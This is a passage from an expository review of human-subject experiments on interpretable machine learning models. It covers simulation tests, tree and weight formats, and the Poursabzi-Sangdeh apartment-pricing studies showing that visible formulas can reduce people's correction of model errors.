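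When the computer is working again, the same skill is of very little use, because it reproduces the score, including its mistakes. A training course that taught everyone to judge as the model does could be considered a great success and still leave the clinic with nobody who catches the model's errors.

For supervision, private information matters more. Goldberg's psychologists had none and could raise the correlation by only about 0.005. If they had interviewed the patients, they might have learned something unrelated to the test scores that correlated 0.4 with the part of the diagnosis that the best weights missed. Combining this information ideally with those weights would have raised the correlation from 0.46 to about 0.58. Meehl's early comparisons don't show whether clinicians can achieve anything like this, because the clinicians who had additional facts were competing with the formula,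 not correcting it. To reach 0.58, the psychologists would have had to leave the weights alone, however odd they looked, and adjust the total only for what they had heard in the interview.

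## Experiments that ask people to predict a model's output

To test whether a model is readable, researchers usually hide its prediction and ask people to work it out. Goldberg's psychologists, by contrast, had to judge the diagnosis itself. If the theory is right, a short formula should help people predict the model's output even when they know nothing about the subject.

### How the tests work

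A forward simulation test measures different things depending on whether participants can see the model while they predict its output. If the receptionist can see the clinic's score, she only has to check three rows and add up the points. If the experimenter takes the score away after some practice, she has to remember it, or at least what sort of patient it flags.

Testing post-hoc explanations takes more care because they can reveal the output people are asked to predict. LIME, for instance, includes an estimated output for the case it explains. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. Participants studied 16 cases with a neural network's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. Next they studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the output for the same new cases again. Hase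 and Bansal credit any improvement to the explanations, though seeing the examples a second time may also have helped.

A counterfactual test starts with a case for which the participant already knows the model's output. The experimenter may either change the case and ask the participant to predict the new output, or ask the participant to find a change that would alter the output.

Guessing on a yes-or-no output scores 50% only if the experimenter includes equal numbers of each output. If the clinic's score predicts attendance for 80% of patients, someone who always answers "will attend" scores 80%. For the same reason, the output should change in half of the cases in a counterfactual test. Participants who know the subject can also score well without understanding the model, because most models are usually right and these participants can simply give the true answers. Hase and Bansal prevented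 this by using equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions. When participants make the change themselves, the chance level is no longer 50%, because the success rate of a random change depends on the data.

With these precautions, Hase and Bansal found few benefits. When a model predicted income from a table of personal data, LIME raised people's accuracy in predicting the model's output by about 11 percentage points (±9), from an average of 71%. None of the other four explanation methods clearly helped with this data. All five were used to explain neural networks, so the results are weak evidence about people who can read the model itself.

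### Trees against weighted sums

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues gave each of 1,000 online participants three whole models to read: a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. They analysed results from the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had made a full effort. The data were artificial and the features had names like "a" and "b", so nobody could draw on knowledge of the subject.

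Participants traced a path through a diagram of the tree. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet of multiplications and additions. They then saw the same case with one feature slightly changed and gave the new output. They could see their earlier work but had no blanks to fill in.

| Model | Right on the original case | Right on the changed case | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
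| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The study had no comparison group without a model, but because the features were meaningless, such a group could only have guessed. People could therefore use all three models to some extent, and they used the tree best. Logistic regression had no reliable advantage over the neural network on the original case, but it did on the changed case, where people given the network did no better than chance.

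The worksheet probably made logistic regression look harder than it is. It used weights such as −0.09 and −0.26, and participants had to put the total into the formula 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer "yes" if the result was above 0.5. The result is above 0.5 whenever the total is above zero, so they could have skipped the formula and checked the sign of the total. A score using whole-number points would also have avoided the decimals.

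Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each prediction. Each branching in a tree takes three operations, which are fetching the feature, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the feature with the threshold. The end of the path takes two more. In their example, one case passes through 5 branchings and needs 17 operations, and another case in the same tree passes through 10 and needs 32. How hard a tree is to use may therefore depend on the case.

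Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, whatever the type of model. Accuracy clearly fell only for trees. It showed no trend for regressions or neural networks, possibly because their operation counts varied less. People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one. No tree or regression in the study took that many operations, so the failures may have been due to the networks' size or to their structure.

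### Tables, rules and new concepts

A small tree can be rewritten as a table or a set of rules without changing its predictions. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared these layouts in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* and found that people answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables. A table gives each combination of conditions a fixed place, so the reader can go straight to the right one. But a full table of yes-or-no conditions doubles in length with each added condition, from 8 rows for three conditions to 1,024 for ten, so this advantage is limited to small models.

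Each rule in a decision set can be read on its own, unlike the rules in a rule list. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec argued in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016) that this makes individual cases easy to work out, because the reader can look for the rule that fits and ignore the others.

The wording of the rules affects how long that scan takes. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan and colleagues found that almost any added complexity slowed people down. Extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them much more than repeated variables did. Suppose the clinic defined a "high-risk booking" as one made more than four weeks ahead by someone with a recent missed appointment, then used that term in its other rules. The rules would be shorter, but the reader would have to remember the definition. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability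 of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues explain that they had expected such named concepts to save time. Writing out the two conditions each time may be better.

According to Slack and colleagues, the experiments by Lage's group involved 900 people and found no significant link between the complexity of the rules and people's accuracy. People made up for the harder rules by taking longer. A receptionist with a queue may not have that extra time, so she could make more mistakes instead.

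Still, the shortest model may not always be best. Piltaver and colleagues warn in *What makes classification trees comprehensible* that equating comprehensibility with simplicity can produce models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

### A linear model that people could not predict

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, used a linear model that classifies hotel reviews as genuine or fake. It adds up a weight for each word and is right 88% of the time, while people are right about 60% of the time. Participants guessed the model's classification of a review, then edited the review to make the model less confident. In the practice rounds, one group saw each review's words highlighted according to their weights after guessing, while a control group saw no highlights. Every third review was a test, in which neither group saw highlights.

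The highlights did not clearly help people predict the model's output. Accuracy was 54.5% with them and 53.1% without. The estimated effect was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.7. Both accuracy figures average every guess in a session of about 90 minutes, including the first ones, when people had seen little of the model. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits to each review and saw how the model responded.

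Readers of Slack's regression did better, at 64%, but their task was much easier. They had at most five features and could see all the weights. Readers of the hotel reviews had to deal with dozens of words and remember weights they had seen only in other reviews, and they never saw the complete formula. The null result is therefore evidence that people can't learn a large linear model from scattered examples. It is weak evidence about a short formula that people can see while they predict, although both models are linear and much of the literature counts both as interpretable.

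The editing results were a little better. While the highlights were visible, people reversed the model's verdict on 37% of reviews, compared with 8% in the control group. Once the highlights were gone, the two groups were almost equal, at 16% and 15%. People who had practised with highlights still lowered the model's confidence by about 3 points more than the control group did. This difference is significant at the 5% level according to the paper's text, but only at the 10% level according to its table, which gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0.

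For another condition, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate a neural network and gave people its 20 strongest words for each verdict, along with highlights. In the test rounds, these people reversed 32% of the network's verdicts by editing the reviews, compared with 12% in a control group, but they were no better at predicting the verdicts. This was a post-hoc explanation, but the difference between editing and predicting probably applies to formulas too. A person can edit a review knowing only that some word counts towards "fake", but to predict the verdict she has to weigh that word against everything else in the review.

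### Rules and weights, read and remembered

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of formats. Its main study had 340 participants and more than 27,000 trials. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part, so the results describe only the half or so of volunteers who understood the instructions best.

Each model used six features to classify either wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or poisonous. One group saw a small decision tree and another saw a list of weights. A third group saw one or the other, chosen at random for each trial. All participants did some trials with the explanation on screen and some without it. In the forward test, they learned the right answer after each prediction.

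However, the predictions came from a neural network that the tree and the weights only approximated. The tree and the weights are therefore post-hoc explanations, although they look just like transparent models. The researchers chose cases in which the approximation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so a person who applied the tree perfectly would have scored 90%, rather than the 100% she would have scored with a real transparent model.

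When people could see the tree, they correctly predicted the network's output for 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines. When they worked from memory, they were right for 63.9% of each. Taking the weights away made no significant difference for people who had been given them. This group did better than the tree group on wine when both worked from memory (72.3% against 63.9%), but worse on mushrooms when both could see their explanation (65.6% against 78.7%).

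Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to internalise than rules. That fits the wine results, but another possible explanation is that people made little use of the weights when they had them. Every group received some explanation, and the feedback alone could have taught participants a lot about which wines the network favoured. The mushroom result is easier to interpret because the features have less regular effects, which a tree can represent but a single weight per feature cannot. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller.

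Increasing the number of weights from three to six, or the depth of the tree from two levels to three, had no significant effect. This doesn't contradict Slack and colleagues, whose example tree had ten levels.

### How people reason with them

In an earlier study, 24 students thought aloud while using the same kinds of explanation, which let Rawshan and colleagues identify seven strategies. Three were for predicting the output:

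- With weights, some students multiplied and added roughly, skipping the small terms. This broke down when the total was close to zero.
- Others ignored the sizes of the weights. They looked at which features were unusually high or low and remembered only whether each one counted for or against.
- With a tree, students followed the path from the top. Without it, they mixed up thresholds or forgot which feature came next.

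The other four were for changing the output:

- Some students worked backwards from the weights. One had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for height, so he divided and concluded that height had to fall by a bit more than 3.
- Others picked a feature that they remembered as important and moved it until the change felt large enough.
- With a tree, students pushed a feature across a threshold, usually the first or the last one on the path.
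- With either format, some repeated whatever change they had made before, even if it didn't suit the new case.

The researchers then built a computer model of a person choosing among these strategies and fitted it to the answers in the main study. In simulation, rough arithmetic was right for only 48% of wines, while going by high and low features was right for 73%. For mushrooms, arithmetic did better, at 63% against 53%, apparently because the numbers were smaller. These figures come from simulated people, but the simulation matched the real groups' accuracy in the forward test to within about 2 points. The results suggest that large numbers on a feature can make even a formula with few terms harder to use.

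People were much worse at changing the output. On wine, the weights group succeeded in 43.6% of attempts and the tree group in 26.8%. On mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly.

Part of the difficulty came from the approximation, because a participant could correctly calculate how far to move a feature and still fail if the network's threshold was different from the approximation's. In the fitted model, larger changes succeeded more often, as expected if the two thresholds differed. With a transparent model, a correct calculation would always work, so these figures probably underestimate what people could do with one. But repeating an old change would still be a bad habit, and according to the fitted model, people in the tree group did so in about 43% of trials.

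### When the explanation is only partly right

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the accuracy of an explanation. A simulated AI sorted curves into two classes according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The explanation was a coloured highlight that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

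| Overlap with the right area | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive, but in the 70% group the explanation had lost most of its value. People did not fully notice the loss. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect highlights.

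The study used curves and highlights rather than tables and formulas, so its percentages don't apply to tabular models. It does support one argument for transparent models, that people can't easily tell when an approximation is misleading them. But even with perfect highlights, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. The highlights showed where to look, but people had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered, whereas a tree or a score would have shown them the rule.

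Of those 23 good predictors, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used. Nine described a wrong pattern, and two offered none.

### Choosing a format

If people can see the model while they use it, a shallow tree or a small table is the safest choice, particularly when the effect of one feature depends on another. If they only need the prediction, the length of the path they follow through the tree matters more than the size of the whole tree. If they also need to know how to change the prediction, they may have to look at other branches, so the whole tree should be small.

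Weights suit data in which each feature has a steady effect, and they are probably better for people who must work from memory. Using few features, with small whole numbers as weights, should make the arithmetic easier. In the apartment-price experiments, people predicted the output of a visible formula better when it had two features than when it had eight. With hundreds of features, as in the hotel reviews, readers can expect to learn at most the direction in which a few of them shift the prediction.

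These recommendations leave out two of the main forms of transparent model, additive models and points scores with whole-number weights. None of the studies by Slack, Arora or Rawshan and their colleagues tested either one, though a points score ought to be easier to work out than anything on Slack's worksheet.

### Why good simulators can miss errors

In a test like Hase and Bansal's with 32 cases, the model is wrong on 16 of them. A participant who predicts the model's output perfectly scores 100%, even though 16 of her answers are wrong about the true outcome. An expert who correctly gives the true outcome in every case scores 50%, the score expected from tossing a coin. Balancing the model's right and wrong outputs makes this a good test of simulation, but it also means that a participant gets no credit for knowing when the model is wrong.

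Other studies gave participants even less chance to detect errors. Slack and colleagues chose artificial data that every model could classify perfectly, and the AI in Baer's experiment was always right. In their study with students, Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. This is sensible when testing whether people can read a model, but not when testing whether they can detect its errors.

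Once the prediction is on the screen, counterfactual simulation may help the receptionist more than forward simulation, because it shows her which facts decided the case. If a patient has 4 points and one of them is for being under 30, she knows his date of birth is worth checking. People in the wine experiment found counterfactual simulation the hardest skill.

Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score. The lawyer may want to check that the court calculated the score correctly, and to argue about how much it would change if the client's record were slightly different. A lawyer who can simulate the model can do both, but neither would reveal that the model is wrong about this client.

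## Experiments that show the same model open or hidden

In four experiments, first posted in 2018 and published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people notice its errors. They showed all 3,800 lay participants the model's predictions but showed only some of them the formula. In three of the experiments, people who could see the formula corrected a large mistake less than people who could not. The researchers had expected the formula to help people catch the model's mistakes.

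The team pre-registered all four experiments by publicly filing their hypotheses before collecting data, so readers can check which results the team predicted and which it noticed afterwards.

### The same prices on four screens

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, square footage, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to a subway station and a school. Most participants also saw a price predicted by a linear model. The simpler version of the model used two of the eight facts:

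price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The team built an eight-feature version by keeping these three numbers and fitting weights for the other six features. Both versions explain 82% of the variation in prices. The team chose the experiments' typical apartments only from those for which both versions predicted the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000.

Participants were randomly assigned to the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with the weights either visible or hidden. All four groups saw the same typical apartments with the same predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the display.

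Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants which features the model used even when the model was hidden. Every screen had arrows from those features to a box labelled "model", and participants had to answer a question about the number of features correctly before they could start. The experiments therefore measure what seeing the weights adds for people who already know the inputs, which is the comparison needed to test the theory. They don't measure the benefit of knowing the inputs, because every group with a model was shown them.

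### Where the formula goes wrong

Consider an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicts

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000,

which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom instead of three, the prediction would be $816,000. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the price without adding any floor space.

A weight of $350,000 per bathroom works reasonably well for ordinary apartments, probably because a home with three bathrooms usually also has several bedrooms and other expensive features. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that the model doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

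The eight-feature model makes almost the same mistake, predicting $1,475,960, even though it uses the number of bedrooms. A weighted sum can add or subtract a fixed amount for each bedroom, but it can't make a third bathroom worth less in a one-bedroom home than in a four-bedroom one. So the two groups faced slightly different problems. The single bedroom was a broken-leg cue only for people with the two-feature model, which didn't use it. The eight-feature model's error came from how it combined the facts it had.

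The team invented this apartment because no real one in their data led both versions to the same badly wrong prediction. It has no selling price, so the size of the error is unknown, but real one-bedroom apartments in the study give some idea of it. One with 750 square feet and one bathroom sold for $849,000, and one with 788 square feet and one bathroom sold for $1.17 million. A third, with 750 square feet and two bathrooms, sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million, which was $541,000 too high. The team used this third apartment as their second unusual case.

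The researchers could see this fault in the weights and used it to design the unusual apartments. Participants could hardly have learned it from experience, because apart from studios, none of the practice or typical apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

### The first experiment

The team recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each of them $2.50 regardless of accuracy. About 250 people saw each version of the model, and a fifth group of similar size had no model. All participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price after each one.

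They then went through twelve new apartments without learning the prices. For each apartment, people with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the selling price themselves. The two unusual apartments always came last, because people tend to trust a model less after they see it fail.

These are the average results for the ten typical apartments:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's output | Distance of their estimate from the model's prediction | Error of their estimate |
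|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the team had predicted, people guessed the model's output best when they could see the two-feature formula. But people who could see the eight-feature formula made larger errors than people who couldn't.

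The team had also predicted that people would follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but the experiment found no statistically significant difference. People's estimates were on average $155,000 from the visible model's prediction and $151,000 from the hidden model's (p = 0.5). If the two displays had the same effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

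This comparison changes both the number of features and the visibility of the weights, but an analysis in the paper's appendix separates the two. Averaged over both versions of the model, people who saw the weights gave estimates about $12,000 further from the model's predictions than people who didn't (p = 0.016). This result is directly relevant to whether transparency helps people follow a model when they should, but the main text doesn't discuss it.

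Participants with a model would have estimated the prices of these apartments more accurately if they had followed it more closely. They did much better than people without a model but were still wrong by about $237,000 on average. Judging by the prices in the appendix, copying every displayed prediction would have reduced the average error to about $165,000.

On the three-bathroom apartment, where the model's prediction was far too high, people who could see the weights stayed closer to that prediction than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). On ordinary apartments, where the model was better than people were, those who could see the weights moved further from its predictions. Seeing the weights therefore seems to have made people use the model worse in both cases, and a general increase in trust can't explain both results.

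People given the visible two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people given the hidden eight-feature model, but they followed the predictions no more closely.

The two-bathroom apartment had a real price, so the team could measure people's errors against it. People who saw the weights made larger errors than people who didn't (p < 0.001). But the four groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction (p = 0.38).

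The two measures can disagree because distance, like weight of advice, doesn't show direction. Estimates of $1.1 million and $1.3 million are equally far from the two-feature model's prediction of $1.2 million, but only the first improves on it. If every estimate had fallen between the real price and the prediction, each dollar further from the prediction would have been a dollar closer to the real price, and the two measures would have agreed. They didn't, so some participants must have guessed outside that range. The missing direction matters for the three-bathroom apartment, where the team had to rely on distance alone.

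Simply having a model also made participants less accurate on the two-bathroom apartment. Their estimates were closer to the real price than the model's prediction was, but people who had never seen a model came closer still.

### Lower prices, new participants

New York prices may have confused people who live elsewhere, so for the second experiment the team divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought the average apartment price to $120,000. The team adjusted the models to match and recruited 750 new participants.

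This time the team expected that seeing the weights would make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, and that the effect would be larger for the more unusual apartment. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights did again stay closer to the model's prediction (p < 0.001). On the two-bathroom apartment, the difference in distance from the model's prediction was not quite significant (p = 0.07), but the estimates of people who saw the weights were again further from the real price (p = 0.008).

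The other main results also replicated. People's guesses of the visible two-feature model's output were off by $12,000 on average, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups. They followed it no more closely than the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.63). The small difference in stated confidence did not reappear.

The second experiment is the best evidence for the harm because the team predicted its direction in advance and tested it on new participants. But these participants saw the same apartments as before, so the replication doesn't show that the harm extends to other kinds of error.

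### Own estimates before the model

The third experiment measured weight of advice. This required first estimates that the model hadn't influenced, which proved difficult to get.

In a pilot study, participants priced an apartment, saw the model and its prediction, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed that participants who saw the visible two-feature model soon gave first estimates unusually close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned from earlier apartments the price of a bathroom and of a square foot. This learning resembles the benefit of task information in the older experiments on learning from cues, but it meant their first estimates were no longer independent of the model.

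In the main experiment, the 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve apartment prices before they heard about any model. They then saw the apartments again, with their first estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final price, without having to guess the model's output at any point.

Average weight of advice was 0.64 in both groups that saw the model's weights, 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model. The pre-registered comparison was again between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.21). But another table in the appendix compares both visible groups with both hidden groups, and there people who saw the weights moved further towards the model's predictions (p = 0.001).

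Seeing the weights was associated with staying further from the model's predictions on typical apartments in the first experiment, but with moving closer to them here. The team pre-registered neither comparison, so both need testing with new data. Still, it is probably too simple to say that transparency makes no difference to how closely people follow a model, because the effect may depend on whether they form their own opinion first.

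The harm on the unusual apartments did not recur. The groups that saw the weights did not differ significantly from the others in how far they departed from the model's prediction, on either the two-bathroom apartment (p = 0.34) or the three-bathroom one (p = 0.85). Of the four experiments, this one is the most favourable to transparency, because people who saw the weights used the model more where it was generally reliable and apparently did no worse where it failed.

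Another group saw the hidden eight-feature model's display labeled "Human Expert" instead of "Model". Their weight of advice was 0.61, almost the same as the 0.60 for people who believed a model had made the predictions. In earlier research, people who knew nothing about the quality of the advice followed a computer more than a person. The team suspects this preference fades as people gain experience with the advice.

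### A warning beside the apartment

The researchers thought the harm had disappeared because pricing every apartment beforehand made people look more carefully. Otherwise, they thought, people might overlook an apartment's odd layout when the formula filled the screen with extra numbers. The fourth experiment tested whether drawing attention to the layout would have the same effect.

The 800 new participants saw the two-feature model with its weights either visible or hidden. They did not guess the model's prediction, and they estimated each apartment's price only after seeing that prediction. They priced five typical apartments, then the invented three-bathroom apartment from the earlier experiments, an ordinary one-bedroom apartment, and a second invented apartment. Both invented apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, but the second had only 350 square feet. The model predicted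 a price of $1.14 million for it, and would have predicted $440,000 if it had a single bathroom.

Half of the participants saw a red message next to each of the two unusual apartments. The message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked people to take it into account. The average estimates were:

| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1.52 million | $1.14 million |
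| Weights visible, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Weights hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights visible, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Weights hidden, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights priced both apartments about $110,000 higher than people who didn't (p < 0.001 for each). With the message, the gap was zero for the larger apartment and a non-significant $50,000 for the smaller one (p = 0.10). This time the researchers checked whether estimates were above or below the prediction, so a guess higher than the model's no longer counted as a correction.

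They tested the gap separately with and without the message, which is less direct than testing whether the message changed the size of the gap. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics suggests that it did for the larger apartment, but the evidence for the smaller one is weak.

The message also helped people who couldn't see the weights, by $50,000 and $80,000, so they had missed something too. Even the best groups priced the larger apartment at $1.27 million, more than the price of any of the three real one-bedroom apartments mentioned above. Everyone seems to have stayed too close to a bad prediction, and seeing the formula made this worse.

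### Why seeing the weights might hide the error

The harm appeared under some procedures and not under others, which helps to narrow down the cause.

| Experiment | Guessed the model's output first | Gave their own price first | Saw a warning | Seeing the weights reduced correction of the 726-square-foot apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes | No | No significant effect |
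| Fourth, without message | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fourth, with message | No | No | Yes | No significant effect |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's output stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. People who saw the two-feature formula could correctly guess that the model would predict about $1.5 million, and then had this high number in front of them. People with a hidden model guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. Their guesses about the model were wrong but gave them a more sensible number to start from.

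Anchoring on that guess can't fully explain the harm, because the harm came back in the fourth experiment, when nobody had to guess the model's output. Anchoring may still have added to the harm in the first two experiments.

The other proposed cause is information overload, by which the researchers mean overload of visual attention. When the display shows more numbers, people are less likely to notice any particular one, such as the three bathrooms. The researchers distinguish this from the effort of holding numbers in memory. Overload would explain why a message about the layout helped, and why people did better in the third experiment after looking at every apartment without the formula. But those people also had their own first estimate as an anchor, so either cause could explain that result.

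The evidence for overload is indirect. The team didn't track people's eyes or ask whether they had noticed the bathrooms. One result also fits the explanation poorly. If extra numbers make the odd layout harder to notice, eight weights should do so more than two. In the first experiment, the number of features had no significant effect on how far people's estimates for the three-bathroom apartment were from the prediction (p = 0.29). The effect of seeing eight weights also did not clearly differ from the effect of seeing two (p = 0.07). The team dropped the eight-feature model from the fourth experiment because the number of features hadn't seemed to matter much for correcting mistakes.

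Another possibility is that people noticed the three bathrooms and believed the formula. The instructions for the visible two-feature model told participants that each bathroom "is worth $350,000". Someone who knows little about New York property could easily mistake the model's estimate for a fact about the market. The pilot study suggests that people did learn the weights and use them in their own estimates. Someone who did this would multiply by three bathrooms and find $1.5 million quite reasonable. The message would help this person too, because it implies that the usual price of a bathroom may not apply.

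If people overlook the apartment's layout, a designer should put fewer numbers on the screen. If they trust the weights too readily, the designer should instead explain what a weight means and when it stops being reliable. Asking participants at the end how many bathrooms the apartment had would help tell these two explanations apart.

### What the team predicted and what they noticed later

In the first experiment, the team predicted that the groups would differ in how well they corrected mistakes, but not which would do better. Privately, they expected the visible formula to help, so they were surprised when it did harm. They specifically predicted that harm in the second experiment. In the fourth, they again predicted differences but not their direction.

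The researchers developed the overload explanation after the third experiment. In the fourth, they ran pre-registered tests of the effects of the message and of seeing the weights, but people could respond to the message for reasons other than overload.

After the fourth experiment, the researchers returned to the data from the first two. They found that people with the visible eight-feature model guessed its output least accurately, stayed furthest from its predictions on typical apartments and made the largest errors in estimating prices. All three differences from the other groups with a model were significant in both experiments. The researchers see this as further support for information overload, since this group had the most to read.

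But the researchers decided to test this group after seeing that it looked worst, and tests chosen this way make the evidence look stronger than it is. The same pattern appeared in two separate samples, which makes a fluke less likely. Still, the loss in accuracy was small. The largest gap between any two groups with a model was $16,000 in the first experiment, or about 1% of the average price, and $4,000 in the second, or about 3%.

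The researchers also mention a different explanation for this group's results. Some people may have departed from the model because they disagreed with one of its weights, and this cost them accuracy on ordinary apartments. The eight-feature model subtracts money for each additional room. The negative weight makes up for the overlap between total rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but it probably looks like a mistake to most readers.

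### How far the results reach

All four experiments used apartments from the same neighbourhood and the same kind of model, and the participants were lay people who were paid the same regardless of accuracy. An estate agent would know that nobody pays $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. In theory, people with such knowledge have the most to gain from reading a formula, but the experiments provide little evidence about them. A decision tree or a points score might also affect people differently.

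The conclusions about whether people catch the model's mistakes depend on only three unusual apartments, two of them invented. The model overpriced all three because of their extra bathrooms. Anything that leads people to guess lower on such apartments therefore looks like skill at catching mistakes. To rule this out, an experiment would also need apartments that the model underprices, where people would have to guess higher to correct the mistake.

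The participants also had no private information in the usual sense. The two-feature model left out six facts, but all of them could see these on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list eleven published decision aids whose users have much more information than the model uses. One uses seven yes-or-no features about a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, while the judge also knows the charges and hears the defendant's answers. A judge who reads that formula could learn which of these facts it leaves out. In the apartment experiments, the arrows already showed everyone which facts the model used.

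The sessions were also short, and participants did not learn the real prices during the test. Someone who used the formula for months and saw it fail might become better at spotting its weak points, or might stop looking at it.

One team ran all four of these experiments, using one set of apartments. A replication on a different task, with several kinds of error in both directions, would therefore be more informative than another run with the same apartments.

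### Why the team still sees a case for readable models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues still give four reasons for wanting transparent models. Policy makers may need to check that a model used in court doesn't rely on race or a stand-in for race. Developers can find faults more easily, as the team did when they designed the unusual apartments. Some users need to predict what a model will do, and a visible formula with two features clearly helped them do that. People may also be more willing to adopt a simple model. The team didn't test this, but the benefit could be large, because every model in the first experiment reduced people's average error by at least $83,000 compared with having no model.

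The first two of these reasons concern people who examine the model itself and have time to think about what its weights imply. The participants instead had to notice a fault in the formula while pricing an apartment, with the model's answer already on the screen.

The researchers also suggest using a second model to warn users about unusual cases, having users give their own estimate before they see the prediction, and hiding the weights until a user asks for them.

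The fourth experiment supports the first suggestion, but the researchers knew exactly which apartments were unusual and why. An automatic warning would miss some unusual cases and flag some ordinary ones, and people might learn to ignore it.

The third experiment partly supports the second suggestion, but the pilot study shows a problem with it. In practice, people would price one apartment after another with the same formula, as they did in the pilot. After a few weeks, an estate agent who had learned to add $350,000 per bathroom might repeat the model's mistake in her own first estimate, then take the model's matching price as confirmation.

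None of the four experiments tested the third suggestion, which is to hide the weights until someone asks for them. This would keep the screen uncluttered, but a person who sees nothing odd about an apartment has no particular reason to ask.

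## Experiments on overload, anchoring and unwarranted trust

In most of the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the apartment formula corrected a bad prediction less than people who did not see it. Overload, anchoring and too much trust in the weights could each explain this, and experiments on other tasks help to tell these causes apart.

### How much there is to read

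An additive model with twelve features gives the reader twelve charts to interpret. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) measured the mental load of reading such charts and then tried to reduce it. They measured load by counting visual chunks, which are the stretches of a curve between its turning points. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and three chunks. The idea comes from older research in which people took longer to understand a line graph the more often its trend reversed.

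To convert chunks into time, Abdul and colleagues had 305 people study models of Boston house prices with 4, 8 or 12 features. Some features appeared as curves, and the rest appeared either as straight lines in charts of their own or as bars in a shared chart. Participants knew that the charts would disappear before the questions began, and the researchers timed how long they looked. The fitted equation, leaving out terms for age and memory of the charts, is

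log(time) = 0.039 × chunks + 0.071 × straight-line charts + 0.048 × bars + constant.

If the logarithm is natural, each bar adds about 5% to the reading time and each straight line in its own chart adds about 7%. The curves had three or four chunks each, so one curve adds about 14%. By this formula, people need almost three times as long to study twelve curves as twelve bars.

Abdul and colleagues first fitted a version of this equation with separate weights for the number of curves and the number of chunks, and the weight for chunks came out negative. For a given number of curves, people spent slightly less time when the curves had more turns. The two counts rose almost together, so the data can't separate their effects well. Still, the study is better evidence for showing fewer charts than for smoothing the ones that remain.

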